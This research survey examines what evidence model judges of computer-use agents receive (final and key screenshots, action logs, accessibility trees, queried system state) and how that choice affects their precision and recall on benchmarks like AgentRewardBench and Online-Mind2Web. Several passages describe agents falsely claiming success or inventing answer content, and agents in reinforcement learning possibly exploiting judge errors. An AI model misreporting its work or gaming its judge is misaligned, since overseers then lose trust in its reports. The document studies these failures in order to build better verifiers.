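# What Model Judges of Computer-Use Agents Are Shown: Final Screenshots, Key Screenshots, Full Histories and Queried State

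## What a model judge of a computer-use run can be shown

A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates software through its screen, as a person does. After the user types an instruction, a program around the model, usually called the harness, takes a picture of the screen. The model outputs one action, such as a click or some typing, and the harness carries it out and takes the next picture. This repeats until the model marks the task as finished or runs out of steps. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives agents 369 such tasks on a real Ubuntu desktop. Tasks have since become much longer. *OSWorld 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, 2026) reports an average of about 30 steps per task in the original and 318 tool calls per task in the successor, with Claude Opus 4.7 as the agent.

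The record of one attempt is a trajectory, or run. Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, write it as a sequence:

o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ

Each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning the agent wrote before acting. A judge is a model that reads some or all of this record and outputs a verdict on whether the agent completed the task. Most judges are vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The judge receives R(o₁, r₁, a₁, …, oₙ), where R is the function the designer chose to turn a run into model input. R can simply list the actions, or it can use another model to condense the whole history first.

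### Why a model does the judging

The traditional alternative to a model judge is a script for each task. Xie and colleagues wrote 134 evaluation functions for their 369 tasks and spent roughly two hours per task building and examining the check. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *OSReward* that scripts are also useless on stored runs whose machine no longer exists, because they have nothing to inspect. People can read stored runs, but labelling 1,019 of them for that project took about 800 hours.

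Models therefore do much of the judging, and their verdicts are used in benchmark scores and in training. *WeaveBench* (2026) relies on a judge that opens the agent's output files and reviews its steps, whereas *OSWorld 2.0* uses scripted checks wherever it can and leaves about 11.5% of the total score to models. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, and training makes the behaviour in rewarded runs more likely. The judge's "yes" can serve as that reward. Developers also use verdicts to choose which runs a model will learn to imitate. *CUA-Gym* (2026) describes a method in which a task's reward program and a model judge score the same trial runs, and the program is sent back for repair if the two keep disagreeing.

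When a judge accepts a failed run (a false positive), it inflates the benchmark score and, in training, rewards the failure. When it rejects a successful run (a false negative), it makes the agent look worse than it is and discards a good example.

### One task, several kinds of evidence

In an invented example, an agent's task is to "save the open spreadsheet as CSV in Documents, then close the program." CSV is a plain-text format with commas between the cells. The agent opens the save dialog, picks the folder, selects CSV from the list of formats, types "budget.csv", presses Enter and quits the program.

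The last screen shows an empty desktop, which is equally consistent with a successful run and with one in which the agent quit without saving, saved to the wrong folder, or kept the spreadsheet program's own format. It doesn't even prove that the agent closed the program, since a minimised window also leaves the desktop empty. A judge with a final-state input sees only this last view of the interface, so it has to find out what happened from another source or guess.

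A screenshot of the save dialog is far more useful because it shows the folder, file name and format together, just before the agent presses Enter. A key screenshot, or keyframe, is one that a person or model selects because it bears on whether the agent did the task. This one shows only what the agent was about to do. If a second dialog then offered to keep the program's own format and the agent clicked the wrong button, the screenshot would look the same.

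The action log lists the clicks and keystrokes in order. Here it contains the exact text typed, "budget.csv", so the judge doesn't risk misreading it in a blurry screenshot. The clicks are less helpful, because a judge can tell that a click at pixel (412, 318) selected "CSV" only if it knows where the list of formats was on the screen. The log also doesn't show where the text was entered, since the entry would be the same if the cursor had been in a spreadsheet cell.

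An accessibility tree is a structured text list of the elements on a screen, with their labels and states, which operating systems produce mainly for screen readers. For the dialog, it might contain a line like "File type: Text CSV, selected", so the judge gets the format as text and doesn't have to decipher small print. The raw tree can be enormous. Xie and colleagues mention millions of tokens (the word fragments in which models read text) and filtered theirs down to a compact table. *OS-Omni* (2026) notes that the tree's quality also depends on the platform and the application, and that some metadata is incomplete or absent. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a screenshot keeps visual relationships that the tree lacks, while the underlying page structure can reveal meaning that isn't visible in the pixels.

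Everything so far describes the interface. Whether the file exists is a fact about the system state, which is what files, databases and settings actually contain, whether or not a screen shows it. Listing the Documents folder after the run shows whether the file is there, and opening the file shows its format. In the scripts in *OSWorld*, one function fetches the file or setting from the virtual machine and another tests it. *OpenComputer* (2026) also runs its checking commands inside the machine once the agent has stopped. Such a query can still miss damage. If the agent overwrote a different "budget.csv" that the user wanted to keep, the listing would look correct, and only a comparison with the starting state would reveal the loss.

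A judge can also be shown the agent's own account, which includes its reasoning, progress reports and closing message. The closing message might be "I saved the spreadsheet as CSV in Documents and closed the program," which an agent can write whether or not it is true. Designers differ in how they treat this material. The judge in *EVIDENT* (2026) is not allowed to count an agent's thoughts as evidence unless the same information is visible on a screen. The judge prompt in *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) makes the record of messages, actions and tool outputs the primary evidence and screenshots secondary, so a tool output can satisfy a requirement that no screenshot shows. But a claim that appears only in the final message still does not count.

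### Three ways for evidence to fail a judge

Suppose the agent saved the file in Downloads by mistake, and the judge accepted the run anyway. This wrong verdict can have three different causes.

The evidence may never have been recorded. The harness may have taken no screenshot while the dialog was open, and nobody may have listed the folders before the virtual machine was reset. No judge, however capable, can recover the fact afterwards. Dong and colleagues warn that logs without screenshots, tool responses or state changes can make later diagnosis impossible. They also note that desktop work often passes through a clipboard, a file or a setting that is no longer visible by the time it matters. The only way to keep such evidence is to record more during the run or query the machine before the reset.

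The evidence may have been recorded but not shown to the judge. The stored run contains the dialog with "Downloads" in the folder field, but the judge received only the empty desktop. In this case, a better choice of input would help. Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026) stress in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* that a failure may appear briefly in a single screenshot deep inside a long run, so they regard a judge that inspects only the last screen or a fixed subset as an approximation.

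The judge may instead have overlooked evidence it was shown. In that case, the dialog and its folder name were in the input, and the judge still said yes. More screenshots will not fix this and may make it worse because, as Rosset and colleagues also argue, the relevant image is hard to find among many others. The basic tradeoff in designing the input is that sending the whole run guarantees that the judge receives the dialog but also surrounds it with irrelevant material.

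One way to ease the tension is to let the judge choose what to look at. *AgentHorizon* (Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a direct judge, which gets a fixed representation of the run in one request, from an agentic judge, which uses tools to open the parts it chooses. An agentic judge may therefore miss the dialog because it never opened an available screenshot. Some agentic judges can also look beyond the stored record. The one in *AJ-Bench* (2026) can act in the live environment, so it could open the Documents folder itself.

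### Counting the errors

Suppose people have checked 100 runs and found that the agent succeeded in 40 and failed in 60. The judge accepts 36 of the successes and 15 of the failures.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent succeeded | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Agent failed | 15 | 45 | 60 |
| Total | 51 | 49 | 100 |

Recall is the share of successful runs that the judge accepts, here 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of failed runs that it accepts, here 15 of 60, or 25%. Precision is the share of accepted runs that were real successes, here 36 of 51, or 70.6%. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the judge's accuracy on successful runs (90%) and on failed runs (75%), which is 82.5%.

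Plain accuracy here would be 81%, close to the balanced figure, but the two can differ widely. A judge that rejected every run would be right 60% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 50%, as it is for any judge that always gives the same answer.

Precision has a different weakness that matters when comparing studies, which is that it depends on the share of successes in the data. If the same judge evaluates 1,000 runs of which 100 succeeded, then at the same rates it accepts 90 of the successes and 225 of the 900 failures. Its precision drops to 28.6%, while its balanced accuracy is still 82.5%.

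The most important metric depends on how the judge is used. A developer who trains on accepted runs will care about precision, because in the first example 15 of the 51 accepted runs, or 29%, are failures. *AgentRewardBench* uses precision as its main metric for this kind of reason. In a benchmark score, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections can partly cancel. The judge above would report a 51% success rate when the true rate is 40%. If it had instead wrongly rejected 15 successes and wrongly accepted 15 failures, it would have reported exactly 40% despite 30 wrong verdicts. The benchmark score would be accurate even though the verdicts would be terrible for training.

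The names vary between papers. Sun and colleagues call recall "success recall" and also report "fail recall", which is 100% minus the false-positive rate (75% in the example). Balanced accuracy, by convention, gives both kinds of error equal weight. If a false positive is ten times as harmful as a false negative, it is better to look at the two rates separately.

### The image budget

A model can take in only so much at once, and every image costs money and time. As long as the cost of an image follows its number of pixels, the designer can trade sharpness for quantity. Halving both sides of a screenshot cuts its pixels to a quarter, so four times as many fit. A desktop screenshot in *OSWorld* measures 1920 by 1080 pixels. With a budget of three at full size, the trade looks like this:

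| Size of each screenshot | Pixels in each | Screenshots that fit |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 × 1080 | 2,073,600 | 3 |
| 960 × 540 | 518,400 | 12 |
| 480 × 270 | 129,600 | 48 |
| 240 × 135 | 32,400 | 192 |

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, use nearly this ladder for phone screens: 16 screenshots at a quarter of the pixels, 48 at a sixteenth, 192 at a sixty-fourth. (Sixteen is slightly over budget by the arithmetic; they call the costs approximately equal.)

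Shrinking a screenshot makes its text harder to read. In the save dialog, success may depend on whether the folder field reads "Documents" or "Downloads", two nine-letter words that both begin with "Do" and end in "s". Letters 16 pixels high at full size are 8 pixels high in the second row of the table, 4 in the third and 2 in the last, where no reader could tell the words apart. Any description of the judge's input would still count that last screenshot as shown, even though the judge could not read the folder name in it.

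Text and screenshots share the judge's limited input space, so a designer who adds one kind of evidence may have to cut another. An accessibility tree for every step, or an agent's long reasoning, can leave too little room for screenshots.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A comparison of two inputs isolates the effect of the evidence only if the judge model, the prompt and the runs stay the same. If a judge given the full history also runs on a stronger model than a judge given only the last screen, its better score may come from the model. A prompt that tells the judge to reject doubtful cases lowers both recall and the false-positive rate, whatever the input. Different sets of runs also vary in success rate and length, and a last screen that is enough to judge a run of eight steps may not be enough for one of two hundred.

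The prompt can't stay identical because it has to describe what the judge is shown, but only that description should change. The effect of the image budget is also easy to overlook. Going from 12 screenshots to 48 within a fixed budget makes each one blurrier, so the result reflects both the added screenshots and the lost detail.

Many published comparisons fail this test, as the researchers who made them sometimes acknowledge. Wang and colleagues complain that existing judges mix several design choices together, and they built a simple judge whose inputs can be switched one at a time. Sun and colleagues likewise start from one standard setting and vary one component at a time. Lù and colleagues caution that the comparisons of direct and agentic judging in *AgentHorizon* change the whole harness, so they do not isolate the effect of screenshot selection.

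The reference labels need the same scrutiny, because the people who wrote them also worked from a selection of the evidence. The annotators of *AgentRewardBench* could open the environment when the screenshots were not enough. Annotators who see only screenshots might well mark the spreadsheet run a success if the dialog looked right but the save failed without a message. A judge that queried the file system and found no file would then be scored as wrong against their labels.

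## The last screen as the main evidence: early web judges and AgentRewardBench

In early 2024, two research groups published model judges for web agents, both using GPT-4V, OpenAI's first GPT-4 model to accept images. One group gave the judge the list of actions and the last screen. The other tried giving it the last one, two or three screenshots, or the whole run, and it did best with the whole run.

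### The action log and one screen

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave their judge the instruction, the agent's actions as text, its reply to the user and the final state of the screen. In one version, the judge received the final screenshot itself. In the other, a small vision model described the screenshot, and a language model then judged the run from text alone. Openly available models could do both steps cheaply, and a person could read the description to see what the judge had been given about the screen.

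Open models captioned screenshots poorly, so Pan and colleagues fine-tuned one on 1,263 screenshots, using descriptions that GPT-4V drafted and people corrected. They also gave it the output of a text-recognition program. They withheld the user's instruction because a captioner that knew the task was more likely to describe things that the task called for but the page did not contain.

The judges were tested on two sets of runs. The first came from WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on self-hosted copies of websites, where each task's hand-written check supplied the reference verdict. For the second, people labelled runs on 120 Android tasks.

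| Judge | Final state as | Accuracy, WebArena | Accuracy, Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | screenshot | 80.6% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4 | caption | 82.1% | 89.8% |
| Mixtral (open) | caption | 74.4% | 92.9% |
| QWen-VL-chat (open) | screenshot | 68.0% | 70.2% |

Using captions apparently reduced agreement only slightly, at least on these tasks. The WebArena column is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the agent had passed only about 15% of the scripted checks. A judge that rejected every run would have agreed with the scripts about 85% of the time, more often than any judge in the table. The scripts were also unreliable. Lù and colleagues later found in *AgentRewardBench* that WebArena's rules accepted only 53.8% of the runs that experts considered successful, so the judge may have been right in some of the disagreements.

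Pan and colleagues left out the earlier screens because including them did not improve the verdicts in preliminary experiments. They put this down to the difficulty that models of the time had with long inputs. The judge therefore had to rely on the action log for everything before the last screen, and sometimes this worked well. For example, if the task is to list a shop's most-searched terms, an unsorted table on the last screen can look plausible, but the log contains no sorting step. The judge caught a failure of this kind. Logged click coordinates did not help the caption judges, which had no image.

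In a sample of wrong verdicts, the researchers attributed about 10% to details missing from the caption and, for GPT-4V, about 5% to misread screenshots. Faulty reasoning accounted for half of the errors with GPT-4 or GPT-4V and 70% with Mixtral. In one caption error, the caption of a map page omitted the driving time and labelled the public-transport time as the driving time. GPT-4V, looking at the same page, got it right. In another case, the agent tried to fork a software project (make its own copy of it) and the site displayed an error message. Every judge missed the message even though it was on the last screen, so they didn't need a longer history or a better choice of screenshot to catch it.

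### From the last screenshot to the whole run

In *WebVoyager*, He, Yao and colleagues (2024) built an agent for live websites such as Amazon and Google Flights and tested how much of its history a judge needs. Their judge received the task, the agent's final answer and the last *k* screenshots, but no action log. They compared its verdicts on 300 tasks with those of people who had seen every screenshot and action. They reported both raw agreement and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect).

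The last three columns below follow from their percentages by arithmetic.

| Screenshots shown | Agreement | Kappa | Runs accepted, of 300 | Wrong rejections, compared with one screenshot | Wrong acceptances, compared with one screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 1 | 75.3% | 0.51 | 143 | | |
| Last 2 | 79.7% | 0.59 | 166 | 18 fewer | 5 more |
| Last 3 | 81.3% | 0.62 | 163 | 19 fewer | 1 more |
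| All | 85.3% | 0.70 | 175 | 31 fewer | 1 more |

Given all the screenshots instead of only the last one, the judge accepted 32 more runs and disagreed with people on 30 fewer (44 instead of 74). Correcting a wrong rejection adds an acceptance and removes a disagreement, while a new wrong acceptance adds one of each. Since the human labels stayed the same, the net change must be 31 fewer wrong rejections and one more wrong acceptance.

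So the whole gain came from recognising successes. This makes sense for tasks with several conditions. The last page may show a hotel's price but not the dates and filters the agent set earlier, and He and colleagues had told the judge not to assume anything the screenshots did not show. Earlier screenshots show those dates and filters.

Adding more screenshots did not, on balance, make the judge accept fewer failures. One likely reason is that the same prompt also instructed the judge to believe the agent's answer when the screenshots didn't show whether it was right. An invented answer therefore passes unless a screenshot contradicts it, and *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) later traced this judge's high false-positive rate mainly to such answers.

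The choice of judge model mattered about as much as the number of screenshots. With the full run, GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.72 but Claude 3 Opus only 0.60, roughly GPT-4V's score with the last two or three screenshots. The agent could take at most 15 steps, so even a full run was short by later standards. *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) still describes the standard version of the protocol as the final 15 screenshots plus the agent's response, with GPT-4o replacing the discontinued GPT-4V, which means that the earliest screenshots of a longer run are left out.

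### The last screen as a reward

*DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used an extended version of the Pan judge as the reward in reinforcement learning. The judge used Gemini 1.5 Pro, with a few human-labelled runs in the prompt as examples. It decided whether the current screen showed a completed task, and the agent received a reward of 1 at the end of the run if so and 0 otherwise. On Android shopping tasks, success rose from 17.7% for the agent trained only on human demonstrations to 67.2% after reinforcement learning.

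The same judge produced those success rates, so an agent that had learned to exploit its mistakes would also have scored well. Bai and colleagues checked for this with human raters and reported an average error of 2.8%. But they compared each agent's overall success rate, so failures marked as successes and successes marked as failures may have cancelled out.

The tasks also suited the judge unusually well. A typical one was to go to costco.com, search for a pair of headphones and select the first entry, which leaves the result on the screen. The researchers removed steps such as adding items to a cart, partly because these often triggered captchas, and simplified the tasks so the judge could evaluate them easily. The trained agent's successful runs averaged four to seven steps. *DigiRL* is good evidence that a last-screen reward can work when the last screen contains the answer, but it has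 little bearing on tasks whose results don't appear there.

### AgentRewardBench and its labels

Until 2025, there was no common set of human-labelled runs for comparing these designs. Lù and colleagues collected 1,302 runs for AgentRewardBench, from agents built on four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 and Qwen2.5-VL). The 351 tasks came from five benchmarks and included shopping, forum posts, open-ended web research and office work in ServiceNow, a business software platform. They set aside 196 runs for development and tested the judges on the other 1,106.

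Six web-agent researchers read each run's screenshots, actions and reasoning, then answered three yes-or-no questions: whether the agent achieved the goal, whether it took unnecessary actions that could cause side effects, and whether it got stuck in a loop. They discussed doubtful cases to settle them. For one agent on WebArena, a second person labelled the runs again and agreed with the first on success in 89.3% of cases, so there is little reason to expect a judge to do much better than 90%.

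The three judge designs differ in how they condense the history:

- The Pan judge, now running on GPT-4o, reads the agent's thoughts and actions plus the final screen, either as a screenshot or as a caption.
- The second design comes from Murty, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *NNetNav*, a method that lets an agent explore websites and afterwards labels what it did, to produce training examples. A language model compares the accessibility trees before and after each action and describes the change. The judge reads the summary of those changes and rates the run from 1 to 5, and a rating of 4 or more counts as success.
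- The simplified judge, which Lù and colleagues designed themselves, reads the address, action and reasoning for every step, plus either the final screenshot or the final accessibility tree. No second model captions or summarises anything. (Wang and colleagues later transferred this judge to phone tasks.)

Even the designs with a final-state input thus receive a good deal of history, as text that the agent wrote or caused.

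### Screenshot against tree

The last column in this table, calculated from precision and recall, gives the number of failed runs the judge would accept for every 100 successful runs in the data.

| Judge and model | View of the interface | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified, GPT-4o | final screenshot | 68.1% | 80.3% | 38 |
| Simplified, GPT-4o | final tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 |
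| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | final screenshot | 69.4% | 76.3% | 34 |
| Simplified, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | final tree | 68.8% | 81.6% | 37 |
| Simplified, GPT-4o mini | final screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 43 |
| Simplified, GPT-4o mini | final tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 54 |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | final screenshot | 64.5% | 86.1% | 47 |
| Simplified, Qwen2.5-VL | final tree | 64.3% | 89.8% | 50 |
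| Simplified, Llama 3.3 | final tree | 67.7% | 79.0% | 38 |
| Pan judge, GPT-4o | final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 34 |
| Pan judge, GPT-4o | caption of final screenshot | 67.7% | 71.9% | 34 |
| NNetNav judge, Llama 3.3 | summary of all changes | 52.5% | 82.4% | 75 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so at least 30% of the runs that each one accepted were failures.

All four models tested with both inputs recognised more of the successes when given the tree, by 3 to 8 percentage points. Precision fell for three of them, though by less than one point for two, and rose for GPT-4o. Only GPT-4o mini showed a real trade-off, accepting eight more successes per 100 but also eleven more failures.

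Lù and colleagues tested that small model further:

| Final state shown to GPT-4o mini | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot and tree | 62.1% | 81.7% |
| Tree only | 61.5% | 86.1% |
| Screenshot only | 64.5% | 78.3% |
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% |

They conclude that the extra information distracts the judge, because adding the tree to the screenshot lowered precision. But it also raised recall by more than three points, and the result comes from only one small model, so I would not rely on that explanation.

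In the bottom row, a judge with no view of the final page still reached 60.7% precision, on data where experts had marked between 17% and 33% of each agent's runs as successful. The action log and the agent's reasoning contained most of what this judge needed. Adding the final screenshot raised precision and recall by about four points each. Comparing the screenshot with the tree therefore means comparing two fairly small additions to the same text.

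The prompt could matter more than whether the judge sees a screenshot or a tree. The Pan judge and the simplified judge on GPT-4o both receive the thoughts, the actions and the final screenshot, yet their recall differs by almost nine points. That difference is larger than the gap between screenshot and tree for any of the four models.

### What each view leaves out

Screenshot and tree gave similar recall on WebArena, but the tree gave higher recall on the basic ServiceNow tasks, a difference the overall figures don't show. On those tasks, GPT-4o recognised 94.6% of the successes with the tree and 81.1% with the screenshot, and the other three models also did better with the tree, by 11 to 14 points. GPT-4o's gap amounts to only five of 37 successful runs, but chance is a less likely explanation because all four models did better with the tree.

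ServiceNow tasks involve lists, filters and forms. A screenshot of such a page may capture only the part inside the browser window, leaving out fields further down. Small text can also become illegible when a model shrinks the image. He and colleagues ruled out most open models of the time for their own agent for this reason, since those models reduced images to 224 or 336 pixels a side. A tree can supply a field's text in both cases. This would explain the ServiceNow result, though nobody has checked it run by run.

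An accessibility tree can also mislead a judge. For example, on pages with calendars and similar components, it becomes so long and convoluted that the relevant entry is hard to find. The *WebVoyager* agent completed 59.5% of its Google Flights tasks with screenshots, but a version that read only the tree completed 7.1%. Unlike a judge, the agent also has to operate the calendar, but a judge checking which date it selected has to read much the same text.

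A tree may also contain elements that the user can't see. In *AgentRewardBench*, the agents ran with the filter for visible elements switched off. An unfiltered tree can include the field below the fold, which helps, but it can also include the text of a closed menu or a message that the page has not yet displayed. A judge could easily mistake such a message for a confirmation. This may partly explain why judges accepted more runs overall when they were shown trees, although the study did not test it.

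Finally, the tree lacks the page's layout. A judge can easily find "the item in the second row, second column" in a picture of a product grid, but to find it in a list of products, the judge would need to know how many columns the browser drew.

### Captions and summaries of changes

The two versions of the Pan judge, one given the screenshot and the other a caption of it written by another model, are practically tied overall but differ by type of task. On VisualWebArena, whose tasks depend on what things look like, the judge found 79.7% of the successes with screenshots and 70.9% with captions, and its precision was also higher with screenshots. On the harder ServiceNow tasks, it found more of the successes with captions, 42.3% against 30.8%. Captions evidently help with dense business pages but lose detail about how a product looks, and in a mixed benchmark the two effects cancel out.

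Change summaries did much worse. Their precision was 52.5%, the lowest of any judge, even though they covered the whole run. The simplified judge used the same Llama 3.3 and reached 67.7% with only the final tree and the agent's text, so the weaker model does not explain the gap. Recall was slightly higher with summaries, but the judge accepted about twice as many failures. The prompts and the rating scale also differ, so the summaries may not account for the whole gap.

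Still, a summary of changes could plausibly lead a judge to accept failed runs. It describes what happened at each step, and a failed run can contain many steps that look like progress. The summary may also omit a value needed to check whether the final page satisfies every condition in the instruction, and the judge cannot recover that value. Such errors would matter in *NNetNav* because the accepted runs become training examples, although precision on its own exploratory runs could be quite different from precision on this benchmark.

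### Four kinds of wrong acceptance

Lù and colleagues also read cases in which GPT-4o accepted failed runs and sorted them into four categories. Their qualitative analysis doesn't report how often each category occurs, but the examples help distinguish cases where the judge lacked evidence from cases where it had the evidence and didn't use it.

AgentRewardBench calls one category of error *grounding mismatch*, meaning that the agent misunderstood what was on the screen. In one example, a user asked for the product in the second row and second column. The agent opened the second product in the first row and wrote that it had chosen correctly, and a judge without screenshots accepted this claim. The judge needed the earlier screenshot showing the grid when the agent made its choice. A final screenshot might not have helped, since by then the agent had left the grid for the product's own page.

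*Misleading agent reasoning* is similar, except that the agent wrongly reports that it succeeded. In one ServiceNow task, the agent had to filter a list by a particular ID. After several failed attempts, it wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated the claim in its explanation. A view of the still-unfiltered list would have refuted the claim. A judge with little visual evidence needs the agent's text to work at all, but in this case the text misled it.

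The other two categories have less to do with the choice of input. In an example of *missed instruction details*, a user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent found it, put it in the cart and stopped. The judge counted the cereal as purchased, although the run contained no checkout or order confirmation. A careful reader of the action log would have noticed the missing checkout.

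In the example of *misunderstood action intents*, the user wanted to know the driving time from an animal shelter in Pittsburgh to Schenley Park. The agent found the route but reported the task as impossible instead of replying with the time. GPT-4o, which was given both the final screenshot and the action log, correctly noted that the travel time was on the screen and accepted the run, although the user never received the answer. Only the last entry in the log revealed the failure.

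## Choosing the screenshots that matter: WebJudge and the Universal Verifier

WebJudge (2025) and the Universal Verifier (2026) both filter screenshots so that the judge gets the ones it needs without too many others. A model first scores each screenshot separately for relevance to the task, and only the high-scoring ones go to the model that gives the verdict. WebJudge gives each screenshot one score for the whole task, whereas the Universal Verifier gives it a separate score for each requirement.

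### How WebJudge works

*An Illusion of Progress?* introduced WebJudge alongside Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on 136 live websites. The judge takes the task, the action log and the screenshots, and reaches its verdict in three steps:

1. A model reads the task alone and lists its key points. For "Browse used Audi cars made before 2015 and sort by lowest price on KBB", these would be used Audis, the model years and the sort order. The prompt forbids adding requirements the user did not state.
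2. A model receives one screenshot at a time, together with the task and the key points. It describes what is on the screen, explains how this relates to the task, and gives a relevance score from 1 to 5. Screenshots that score 3 or more become key screenshots.
3. A model receives the task, the key points, the action log, the key screenshots and the explanations from step 2, and answers "success" or "failure".

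A run of 40 screenshots therefore takes 42 model calls. Step 3 receives the screenshots that pass the threshold, up to a limit. *FocusMem* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on memory for agents, used the official version and gives the limit as 50 images. Its runs stopped after 15 steps, so they never reached that limit. But Operator, OpenAI's browser agent from early 2025, often produced more than 100 screenshots per task.

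The instructions for the verdict are strict about search filters. If the user asks for items between $25 and $200 and the agent sets the filter to $0 to $200, the run fails even if the agent ends up with a $60 item. Whether a run passes can depend on a filter panel that was open for a few steps in the middle.

WebJudge does not read the agent's final answer, because some agents don't give one and others often give wrong answers that mislead a judge. When asked for Nissans and Hondas near Kentwood, Michigan, for example, the open-source agent Browser Use listed cars "near Kentwood" that were in Wisconsin and California. OSU NLP Group's *Online-Mind2Web Leaderboard* similarly tells submitters to log only clicks, typing and other real actions, because invented content in the agent's own text causes many false positives. But without the final answer, WebJudge can't fully check tasks that ask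 for information. It can confirm that the agent found a price, for example, but not that it told the user the right one.

### Agreement with people on Online-Mind2Web

To test the judge, at least two people labelled each of the runs by six agents, and a third settled disagreements. They saw the task, the actions and the screenshots. The table shows how often three judges agreed with these labels when all three used OpenAI's o4-mini. The last-screenshot judge comes from Pan and colleagues, and the judge that receives all the screenshots comes from *WebVoyager*.

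| Agent | Success rate according to people | Last screenshot | All screenshots | Selected screenshots (WebJudge) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 79.7% | – | 85.3% |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 85.7% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 86.0% | 79.0% | 89.3% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% | 87.0% |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 68.0% | 74.3% | 82.3% |
| Operator | 61.3% | 73.3% | 78.3% | 83.7% |
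| Average | 39.2% | 79.5% | 78.7% | 85.7% |

With GPT-4o in place of o4-mini, the averages were 79.4%, 73.9% and 83.6%. A fourth judge came from AgentTrek, a project that generates training runs from web tutorials. That judge reached 66.9% on the three agents whose reasoning it could read. The 85.7% figure is good but less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that rejected everything would have averaged about 61%.

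The results differed widely between agents, which the average doesn't show. WebJudge beat the last-screenshot judge by about 3 points on average for the first four agents in the table and by 12 points for the last two. The judge that saw all the screenshots did worse than the last-screenshot judge on Agent-E, Browser Use and Claude 3.5, but better on Claude 3.7 and Operator.

Run length probably explains some of this. SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use could take at most 25 steps, Claude 3.7 could take 50, and Operator took more. Within Operator's runs, the agreement of both older judges fell as the number of steps grew, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. But Claude 3.7 and Operator also succeeded about twice as often as the others. Relying on the agent's answer lowers the *WebVoyager* judge's agreement more when the agent fails 70% of the time than when it fails 40% of the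 time.

These results don't isolate the effect of selecting screenshots. Unlike WebJudge, both older judges are given the final answer. WebJudge also uses the list of key points and a verdict prompt written for this benchmark, with detailed rules on filters. Any of these differences could account for part of the six-point lead.

### A stricter judge on AgentRewardBench

*An Illusion of Progress?* also tested WebJudge on the expert-labelled runs of AgentRewardBench, where no earlier model judge had reached 70% precision. WebJudge's precision was 73.7% with GPT-4o and 82.0% with o4-mini, but the recall figures in the appendix qualify this result. The last column below again gives the number of failed runs accepted for every 100 successes in the data.

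| Judge | Precision | Recall | Failures accepted per 100 successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan judge, GPT-4o, final screenshot | 67.6% | 71.5% | 34 |
| Simplified judge, GPT-4o, final tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 36 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 25 |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o, with a small model scoring the screenshots | 75.7% | 58.0% | 19 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 10 |

WebJudge has the same recall as the Pan judge on the same model, with about a quarter fewer wrong acceptances. Compared with the simplified judge, WebJudge accepts 11 fewer failures per 100 successes but misses 12 more of the successes. Since failed runs outnumber successful ones in this data, its balanced accuracy is lower. The o4-mini version is stricter still and rejects more than half of the successful runs. That may suit a developer with plenty of runs to choose from, but it would badly understate an agent's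 success rate.

The fourth row is the closest thing in this study to a controlled test of screenshot selection. WebJudge-7B is a small open model (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) fine-tuned to describe and score screenshots as larger models do. It replaces GPT-4o only in step 2, and GPT-4o still writes the key points and gives the verdict. This change lowered recall from 71.2% to 58.0% and raised precision by two points, so the choice and description of screenshots can evidently make a large difference even when the rest of the judge stays the same. On Online-Mind2Web, where o4-mini did the other two steps, the same replacement raised average agreement from 85.7% to 87.0%, so the small model isn't a worse selector in general.

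In the AgentRewardBench test, WebJudge received a log that joined each action to the agent's reasoning, a kind of text that the Online-Mind2Web leaderboard now forbids. Its results may therefore not be due to screenshots alone, even though it used no accessibility trees.

### One ranking for the run or one for each requirement

A single relevance score has a weakness when a task has several requirements. Suppose a user wants a hotel in Lisbon for 12 to 14 June that accepts dogs and offers free cancellation. The run has 60 screenshots, and a model scores each one from 0 to 10 for every requirement and for the task as a whole.

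| Screenshots | What they show | Dates | Dogs | Cancellation | Whole task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 results pages | the dates and a "dogs allowed" filter | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 hotel page | the dates and the words "dogs welcome" | 9 | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 1 pop-up panel | the hotel's cancellation terms | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| 38 others | maps, photos, cookie notices | 0–2 | 0–2 | 0 | 0–2 |

Suppose the final judge can be shown only six screenshots. If we rank the screenshots by the last column, the top six are the hotel page and five results pages, and the pop-up comes 22nd. All six show the dates and the dogs, but none shows the cancellation terms, so the judge has to either reject a run that may have succeeded or trust the agent's account.

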